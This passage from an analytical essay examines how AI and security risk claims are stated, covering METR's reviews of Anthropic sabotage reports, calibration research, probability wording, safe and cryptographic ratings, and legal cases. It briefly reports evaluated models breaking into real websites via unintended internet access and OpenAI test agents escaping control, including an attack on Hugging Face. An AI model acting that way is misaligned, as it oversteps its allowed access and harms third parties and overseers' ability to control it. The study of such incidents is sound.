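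METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. This is more careful than calling the models safe, but "very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million. METR saw the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. However, it warned that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to manipulate the review.

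In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating, "Very low but not negligible", in a sabotage risk report. Anthropic revised the report during METR's review, and METR published assessments of both versions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the revised version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

METR was more critical of another Anthropic document from the same month, a company-wide risk report. One section covered the danger that AI could speed up the development of harmful technology by automating research. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe this way was very low because the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of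 16 employees.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommended adding an option such as "below 1%".

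Anthropic contacted five employees to clarify their initial survey answers, but didn't follow up with those whose answers implied little risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered that question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this statement and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

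METR also objected to the reasoning. It argued that research could speed up dangerously without being fully automated, for example if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. It added that Anthropic had given no argument for its assumption that AI research would be automated before fields such as weapons research.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
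|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not close to doing so | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if all AI developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
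| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the first claim, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because its own tests showed that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to pose the danger, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

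Assurance 2.0 has a way to describe this situation. If P(C) is the probability of a claim before we see the evidence and P(C|E) the probability afterwards, one measure of the weight of the evidence is

log(P(C|E) / P(C))

If a reader is already 95% sure that Opus 4.6 can't replace a researcher, and the survey raises this to 95.5%, almost none of the reader's confidence comes from the survey. Relying on such evidence is dangerous because it would look much the same for a later model that could replace a researcher. The Nimrod engineers were similarly confident before they started their safety case, and it gave them little reason to change their minds.

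METR's independence was also limited, because its agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything from the text. METR wants to remove the veto power in future.

### When "very low" became "low"

In a new risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating covers more capable models, including one used only internally, so it doesn't show that the February rating for Opus 4.6 was wrong.

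The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through the argument in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*. Anthropic divided the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is widespread, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, the risk is

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

Anthropic described these terms with words such as "unlikely" and "low", so nobody can check the multiplication. The terms also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledged that if its models were much better at acting covertly than its tests suggest, many of its other claims would fail too. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would then understate the risk, as with stacked filters.

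Mowshowitz agreed with several of the conclusions but found many of the arguments weak. Anthropic relied partly on its ability to notice misbehaviour, but Mowshowitz pointed to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. The delay contradicts any claim that the company would notice such behaviour promptly, though not the claim that catastrophic harm is unlikely.

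Anthropic also disclosed that its bioweapon filters were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A safety case that assumed the filters covered all use of the models would have been false during those months, even if no contractor asked for anything dangerous. Testing how well the filters work would not have revealed the problem.

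As Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic's argument led to a rating of "very low", but the company rated the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty". Raising the rating was a sensible precaution, but a single word now expresses both how large Anthropic thinks the risk is and how unsure it is of that estimate. If the next report returns to "very low", readers won't know whether the models became safer or Anthropic became more confident. An estimate with a range, such as 1 in 10,000 with a plausible range up to 1 in 100 (invented figures), would show the two separately.

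Anthropic probably has no sound way to produce either figure. The reviewers of DeepMind's case considered assigning probabilities to its evidence but decided against publishing any, because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A made-up range can also seem authoritative when someone repeats it without the explanation, as happened with Microsoft's 99.9%.

But verbal ratings don't remove the guesswork. Someone at Anthropic still had to decide that the risk was "low" rather than "moderate", and outsiders can't see where the boundary lies. A rough number with its assumptions stated at least lets them disagree about something specific. Numbers are most useful for the parts of a safety case that someone can measure, such as how often monitoring catches a planted attack. A single total for the whole case is the least useful number, because a few guesses about unmeasured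 parts can change it greatly.

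## Studies of confident judgement and of how warnings are worded

Many of the probabilities in a safety case are judgements, and so is the decision to call a risk "very low" or a wallet "unhackable". Psychologists have measured how often people are right when they feel sure, and what readers understand when experts describe a risk in words. These studies help explain why absolute claims are so common.

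### How often people are right when they feel certain

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a series of experiments on near-certainty that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in 1977. In one, people saw more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. For each pair, they chose the cause they thought killed more Americans and stated the odds that they were right. Odds and accuracy matched fairly well up to about 3 to 1, but above that, accuracy rose far too slowly to match the odds.

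| Odds stated | Share right if the odds were accurate | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% or more | 85% to 90% |

People who gave the longest odds expected to be wrong at most once in 10,000 answers, but they were wrong at least once in ten. In case they had misunderstood odds, the researchers gave another group a 20-minute lecture on the subject first. That group still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when about 5 to 1 would have been right. In another version, 13 of 19 people agreed to bet money on their answers, although they were wrong on 12% of those they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, compared with the 2% at most that accurate odds would imply.

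The 73% figure doesn't transfer directly to security. Overconfidence depends partly on how researchers ask and on the type of question, and general-knowledge quizzes produce a lot of it. People are also most overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones. An engineer who has tested a filter knows more about it than a volunteer knows about drowning, but it is surely hard to predict whether the filter will withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

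Researchers also test confidence by asking people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the right number. In the experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people's ranges contained the right number only about 30% to 35% of the time. Psychologists call this overprecision, which *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* defines as overconfidence in the accuracy of one's beliefs.

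Researchers disagree about how much of this is real overconfidence. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, cites a study in which ranges that people were 80% confident in contained the truth 39% of the time. When people gave the two ends of the range separately, the figure was 57%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reports that people judge ranges well when someone else supplies them. For chance events with known odds, *Wide of the Mark* found that people's beliefs were too spread out.

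The post argues that people trade accuracy for informativeness. Someone asked when they will arrive for dinner says "5:30ish" because "between 5 and 8" would be safer but useless to the cook. This habit is reasonable in everyday conversation, but a researcher who asks for a 90% range has explicitly asked for the safer answer. Vendors face the same temptation, since "unphishable", if true, gives a buyer more information than "resists most phishing". A reviewer could reduce the problem by giving an engineer a range to judge ("how likely is it that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed?") instead of asking the engineer to supply one.

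Expertise doesn't reliably reduce overprecision. IT professionals who estimated figures about their own industry gave ranges centred closer to the truth than students did, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines over 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 countries, and treats their overconfidence as a problem to correct.

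It is hard to tell which security specialists are well calibrated, because companies often can't check old estimates against what happened. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* tested three substitutes for that check in four surveys of 271 people on cybersecurity: agreement with other experts, experience, and how expert people said they were. Agreement was a reasonable indicator, but it would fail whenever the experts share a mistake, as they did about password rules for three decades. None of these studies scored AI developers on claims about their own safeguards.

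### Whether scoring and training help

Some people learn to match their confidence to their accuracy. The textbook lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters, who all get regular feedback. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 70% of the time.

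Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that forecasts of world events can be well calibrated too. Over three years, thousands of people forecast hundreds of events and received scores. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, and training reduced the gap. The remaining gap was largest among the most confident forecasts.

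A gap of three percentage points between confidence and accuracy makes little difference at 70% confidence, but someone who says 99.9% and is right 96.9% of the time is wrong 31 times as often as claimed. A 99.9% claim is also hard to support with a track record. By the rule of three, a forecaster would need about 3,000 correct forecasts in a row to show, with 95% confidence, an error rate below one in 1,000.

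Training can also improve calibration without improving judgement. Intelligence analysts who took a calibration course became less confident in their answers overall, but no better at telling which ones were right. This is still progress for an overconfident group, but it wouldn't help a board decide which of ten safeguards to worry about, because the analysts would be more doubtful about all ten.

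Security engineers get much less feedback than weather forecasters do. An engineer who is 99% sure that nobody will get past a filter may never find out if someone does.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Even a well-calibrated expert has to communicate the estimate clearly. In March 1951, US intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent, who had worked on the report, meant 65/35 in favour. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

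*NIE 29-1* (1951), the follow-up report, came out that May. It repeated the earlier report's phrase and said that recent developments gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. Readers could tell that the danger had grown, but not whether it had gone from 20% to 30% or from 65% to 80%.

Kent proposed a table of fixed meanings for a few phrases. "Almost certainly not" would mean a 7% chance, give or take about 5 points. His opponents, whom he called "poets", replied that the table gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meanings anyway. Kent admitted the second point. The same reluctance persists in security. *Calibrated Estimates* describes cybersecurity experts who readily rate a likelihood "medium" but doubt that anyone can put a probability on it.

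The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a table like Kent's. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested it on 223 people in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. The participants read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the table, and the rest saw a numerical range in each sentence.

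| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. Confusing sentences may have added to the errors. One, for example, called it "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so double negatives can't explain much of the result.

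*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the range beside the phrase helped. Budescu recommends always printing both.

Readers interpret a probability phrase more accurately when its numeric range appears beside it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and compared the probability range each reader gave with the official one. If the official range is 5% to 20% and a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. A link to the official table raised it to only 39%, partly because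 fewer than half of the readers with the link clicked on it. Defining "low risk" in an appendix would probably work no better than the link.

Readers also disagreed more about negative phrases. Their best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for the positive versions. This is awkward for safety documents, which mostly describe how unlikely something is.

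People who misread "very unlikely" as 33% overestimate the risk, so vague wording doesn't always make readers complacent. But it may encourage writers to exaggerate. A company that believes its product fails once in 1,000 uses, and knows that some readers take "very unlikely to fail" to mean a one-in-three chance, has a reason to write "never". Stating the number would prevent the misreading without exaggerating the product's safety.

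Official tables that define probability terms differ from one another and are of limited use for the smallest risks. "Very unlikely" means below 10% to the IPCC but 5% to 20% to US intelligence agencies, so a 15% risk is "very unlikely" only under the US standard. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so a regulator who reads that phrase can't tell whether the risk is one in 200 or one in a billion. That gap is far wider than the disagreement among Kent's colleagues. AI risk reports that describe a risk as "very low" have the same problem.

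### The case for simple, strong advice

People who write for the public have good reasons to be brief and emphatic. Herley (2009) points out in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that the US government's advice for ordinary computer users in 2009 consisted of 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text. Hardly anyone will follow 51 instructions, so a campaign does better to choose one and make it memorable. MFA was an excellent choice because it works well and most accounts lacked it. A reader given a complete, seven-part claim might close the page before reaching the instruction.

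Exaggeration can also do more good than harm. At the rates Meyer and colleagues estimated for business accounts, a slightly exaggerated slogan that persuaded a million more people to use MFA would prevent about 24,000 account takeovers a year, which seems worth a small loss of accuracy.

This argument assumes that the exaggeration itself persuades people. Use of strong authentication among Microsoft's business customers roughly doubled in the few years after the 99.9% slogan, but no comparison group received a more modest message, and many users had no choice because an administrator switched MFA on for them.

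Herley offers a different explanation for why people ignore security advice, which is that they may be right to. Following advice takes effort from everyone every day, while only a few people would otherwise have become victims. Advice is worthwhile only if

cost of following it < reduction in risk × harm to a victim

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours to it. Advice that prevented every case would save users time overall only if following it took less than one second a day. Herley put US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. If each of them spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year.

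He therefore thinks security experts overstate the benefit of their advice when they describe the worst case. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, so the harm to a victim was about 270 times the average harm per user. He concludes that following the advice often takes more effort than the benefit justifies, not that the advice is bad.

The arithmetic depends on loss estimates that may be badly wrong. Herley himself says in IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017) that the cybercrime surveys he examined can't be trusted to within a factor of 100. His phishing figure is also old and leaves out harm that has no price, such as a stranger reading a journalist's messages.

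MFA passes Herley's test if it doesn't interrupt people too often. Meyer and colleagues estimate that it lowers the yearly risk of compromise by about 2.4 percentage points. If a compromise takes up 10 hours of the user's time, MFA saves an average of 14 minutes a year. At 10 seconds each, 86 login prompts a year, or fewer than two a week, would use up that saving. If a compromise takes up 100 hours, the break-even rate is more than two prompts a day. A user who gets 20 prompts a day and finds MFA a nuisance may be right that it takes more time than it saves. Reducing the number of prompts would change that, while a more forceful slogan would not.

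### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Slogan writers also fear that readers will distrust claims with stated limits. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, people read an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the bare estimate, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge.

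Across the four online experiments combined, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and left trust in its source practically unchanged. Verbal hedges lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article on unemployment, and neither a range nor the word "estimated" affected the trust of its 1,531 participants. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later ran a survey experiment on Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people in several countries, and again found that a range did little damage to trust (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021).

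The slogan writers are therefore partly right. Telling readers that a number "could be higher or lower" makes them trust it less, perhaps because it admits doubt without saying how much. Even a wide range mostly doesn't lower trust. Readers who saw that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a "range between 17,000 and 215,000", trusted the number about as much as readers who saw no range. When the same uncertainty appeared as "±99,000", trust fell by about half a point.

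In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the uncertainty range for some people and doubled it for others, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers might therefore get much the same impression from "1% to 2%" as from "1% to 20%" unless the writer explains what the difference means.

These experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading a short text, not whether they switched on MFA or approved a product. They also didn't test what happens when a confident claim fails. Anne Marthe van der Bles warns in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that people may react badly if they "end up feeling misled" by estimates presented as absolutes. Slogans could plausibly have this effect, but an experiment based on a single reading couldn't detect it.

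### Why users and boards need different claims

A user deciding whether to turn on MFA only needs to know that it is worth the trouble, but a board or regulator deciding whether a safeguard is sufficient needs to know how much risk remains. The table shows how three claims about MFA would affect each decision, using the estimated compromise rate without MFA and assuming that a compromise takes 10 hours of the victim's time.

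| Claimed reduction in risk | Time saved per user per year | Compromises left per year in a firm with 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.1 minutes | 24 |
| 99% | 14.4 minutes | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 14.5 minutes | 0.24 |

The user should make the same choice in all three cases, so an inflated figure does little harm there, but the firm's choice should depend on the figure. With 24 compromises a year, it needs people ready to deal with one every couple of weeks. With 0.24, it might reasonably spend the money on something else. A regulator judging an AI safeguard is in the same position as the firm, except that a single failure could be much worse than a stolen mailbox.

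Boards and regulators also have less need of slogans, because they can ask questions, commission tests and spend an hour on a document as part of their job. It is less clear whether they would read a stated probability more accurately than the volunteers did, because most of these experiments used quiz questions or isolated sentences, and no participant had to approve a safeguard and deal with the consequences.

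A writer can't control who reads a slogan, and an executive may see "99.9%" in the same blog post as everyone else. The safest approach is to state the instruction emphatically without overstating the facts. "Turn on MFA today. It stops most attacks that use a stolen password" is as easy to remember as the 99.9% version, and a board that relied on it would still know to plan for the attacks MFA doesn't stop.

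## How standards and laws state limited assurance

Boards and regulators need to know how much risk a safeguard leaves, and some industries already provide this information when they sell security. An insurer that covers a shop's cash and jewellery may require a safe of a particular class, which specifies how long the safe withstood an attack and which tools were used. More recently, governments have begun to penalise companies for unsupported claims about AI.

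### Burglary ratings for safes

The American testing organisation UL rates safes under its UL 687 standard. UL (2009) lists ten classes, including TL-15, which Qi and colleagues compared with AI safeguards. In a class name, the letters indicate the tools used in the test, the number gives the length of the attack in minutes, and "X6" means that the testers also attack the body of the safe.

| Class | Tools | Where testers attack | Minutes |
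|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Common hand and power tools | Door and front | 15 |
| TL-30X6 | Hand and power tools | Door and body | 30 |
| TRTL-60X6 | Tools and cutting torches | Door and body | 60 |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | Door and body | 60 |

The rules define in advance what counts as a break. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* says a TL-15 safe has been broken into if testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front. Bitfi, in contrast, could dispute whether researchers had really hacked its wallet. Although the dealer sells safes, it describes TL-15 as offering "a limited degree of protection".

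According to Safe and Vault Store, the test clock for a TL-15 safe runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary takes longer than the rated 15 minutes. If a guard arrives within 15 minutes of the alarm, the safe should hold out against a burglar who resembles the testers. The rating would be wrong if testers got through the door in ten minutes. It doesn't cover the back of the safe, so a burglar could cut through there and take the jewellery without proving the rating wrong. The rating also has no expiry date, although portable cutting tools may improve after the test.

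### Attack-potential scores

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, extend this approach to attacks that need more than tools and time. Evaluators score the effort an attack requires on five factors and add up the points. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists the factors as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (the access an attacker needs) and equipment.

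The table shows how a hypothetical attack scores under the general method. The last column shows how the same attack scores after someone has published instructions and software for it.

| Factor | Highest score | First attacker | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | 8 | One expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | Public information: 0 | Public information: 0 |
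| Window of opportunity | 10 | Easy access: 1 | Easy access: 1 |
| Equipment | 9 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | | 15 | 6 |

An attack that scores 14 to 19 requires an attacker with "moderate" potential. If evaluators find no easier attack, they can certify that the product resists attackers one level down, at "enhanced-basic". Anyone who demonstrates an attack worth 12 points refutes that certificate. If an attack worth only 6 points succeeded, the product would fail even the lowest level.

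The rating therefore means that competent evaluators looked for an easier attack and didn't find one, which is weaker than saying none exists. Adding points for time and expertise is also crude. A layperson who works for three months scores 10 points, the same as an expert who works for one month, but many laypeople would never succeed however long they tried.

For smartcards, evaluators score finding an attack separately from using it, because an attack can be much easier to use once a script is on the internet. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) nevertheless adds the two scores. If finding an attack is worth 22 points and using it is worth 10, the total of 32 passes the threshold of 31 for the highest rating, but after the attack is published, everyone else needs only the effort that was scored at 10 points.

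That is tolerable for a bank card if a thief has to steal and dismantle each card. It would be a poor way to rate an AI safeguard, since anyone can copy a published jailbreak for free. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, warns that "scaling of attacks is catastrophic" and notes that remote attacks matter more than physical ones for connected devices. A developer could avoid the problem by reporting the two scores separately. The number of hours the UK's AI Security Institute needs to find a universal jailbreak covers only one of the five factors, and only for discovering the attack.

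### Bits of security and the break of SIKE

Cryptographers say a system has n bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2<sup>n</sup> operations to break it. For 128 bits, this is about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations a second about 11 trillion years.

A security estimate based on the best known attack assumes that no one will find a much better one. In July 2022, that assumption failed for SIKE, a method of agreeing on secret keys that was meant to withstand quantum computers. On 5 July, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition to choose such methods. Its security depended on a mathematical problem called SIDH, which researchers had studied since 2011. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) reports that the best general attack on an ordinary computer took about p<sup>1/4</sup>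 steps, where p is a large prime number that the system uses. In the smallest version, p has 434 bits, so the attack would need about 2<sup>108</sup> steps, each a substantial calculation. SIKE's designers considered this comparable to a 128-bit key.

At the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted a different kind of attack, with code that anyone could run. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that it broke the smallest version in under an hour on a single processor core and solved a $50,000 challenge from Microsoft in under five minutes. The largest version, whose prime has 751 bits, took about 20 hours. That version should have been 2<sup>79</sup> times as hard to break as the smallest by the old formula, but it took only roughly 20 times as long, so a bigger key added almost no security.

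This was a bad failure, but SIKE's designers had stated their claim well. They had named the problem they relied on and the exact key sizes, so nobody could dispute that the attack succeeded, and other cryptographers could work out which systems were affected. David Jao, a co-inventor of SIDH, told The Hacker News (2022) that the attack also broke a variant called B-SIDH, while CSIDH and SQIsign did not depend on the same problem and "as far as we know, are not directly affected".

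A security level in bits doesn't include how confident anyone should be in the underlying assumption, so Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments applies here too. SIDH had survived eleven years of study, which was some evidence that it was secure but not a proof.

### Failure-rate bands in IEC 61508

Engineers who build emergency systems for factories and chemical plants use the international standard IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts only in emergencies, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high, each level is a range for the average probability that the system will fail when needed.

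| Level | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

These bands work well for parts that wear out. A manufacturer can record how often thousands of similar valves stick, and an engineer can combine the rates for a valve, a sensor and a controller into a figure for the whole system. A plant operator whose SIL 2 valves failed one test in 20 would have good evidence that the rating was wrong.

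Unlike a random hardware failure, a design error such as a bug in a controller is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever its triggering condition occurs. IEC 61508 therefore applies its calculations to random hardware failures and deals with design errors mainly by prescribing stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels. Attackers look for design errors, and one who finds the triggering condition doesn't have to wait for it to occur by chance.

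An AI developer could reasonably use such a band to state how often its monitoring server crashes. A band for how often jailbreaks get past the monitor would be valid only for the attacks in the test.

### The EU Code of Practice

Rules for AI developers mostly lack such scales, but some require developers to explain their reasoning. In July 2025, the European Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models.

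A company that signs the code must submit a report on each such model. The report must give a detailed justification for considering the systemic risks acceptable, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". Most AI safety statements don't include such conditions. A developer might write, for instance, that its argument fails if anyone finds a universal jailbreak for biological questions, so that readers would know how to respond to news of one.

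The code has no minimum standard for these conditions, so a developer could choose ones that will almost certainly never occur. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Companies can decline to sign and show compliance in another way. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time to see how strictly it reads such reports.

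### False-statement bans in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

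The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) narrowly defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that an AI agent never leaks a user's email would probably fall outside that definition. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The law counts a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

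New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act bans large developers from making "materially false or misleading statements" about compliance with their frameworks, with the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state can sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

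An earlier version of the New York law, as the National Law Review described it, banned only false statements that a developer made "knowingly". An executive who sincerely called a model impossible to misuse, without having tested it, would have had a good defence. The new wording requires such a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere. This matters because people who make overconfident claims usually believe them.

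Neither law makes it easy to challenge a vague claim. A prosecutor could test the claim "our filters check every conversation" against the company's logs, but it would be much harder to prove that a risk the company called "very low" was moderate.

### The FTC's case against Workado

US consumer protection law already covers exaggerated claims about ordinary AI products. Workado sold a tool that it claimed could tell AI-written text from human writing with over 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic text, while customers used it on marketing material. The tool was right about 53% of the time on AI-generated text that wasn't academic.

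The 98% figure might have been accurate for student essays. The failure came from applying a figure measured on one kind of text to another. A developer could make the same mistake by applying a jailbreak rate measured on old attacks to new ones.

The FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it. The "unsupported" ground is the most useful for security claims, because the agency only has to show that the seller lacked adequate evidence that the product works, not that the product fails. This partly solves Herley's problem of claims that nobody can refute, since the seller must have the evidence before making the claim.

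The Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado must have and keep reliable evidence for any claim it makes about how well such products work. It also had to email its customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required it to post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. As in the Tapplock case, the company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

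### State lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company claimed without basis that its harmful products were safe. The states say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. They say even the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings misleadingly suggested that it was safe.

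*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", though it would "continue to work with experts". No product is perfect, so that admission can't help a parent decide whether ChatGPT is safe enough. Readers could test the "industry-leading" claim only if OpenAI said which protections it meant and how it had compared them with its competitors'.

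Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents could date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. That timing would weaken a claim about the current product but not one about what OpenAI told parents earlier. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

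California sued on 16 November over OpenAI's experiments, including the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran these tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". The quoted words are the state's summary. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, the promise was absolute, and OpenAI's own account would contradict it, because the company says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

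The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, anyone relying on the public disclosures would have underestimated the number of incidents by a factor of about three.

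Whether a security claim is true can depend on which asset it refers to. OpenAI said the July attack did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. These statements can both be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers.

California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only 53 undisclosed incidents, the total would be $265,000. If it counted a violation for each person who read a misleading statement, and a million people had read one, the total would be $5 billion.

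### Whether liability makes companies say less

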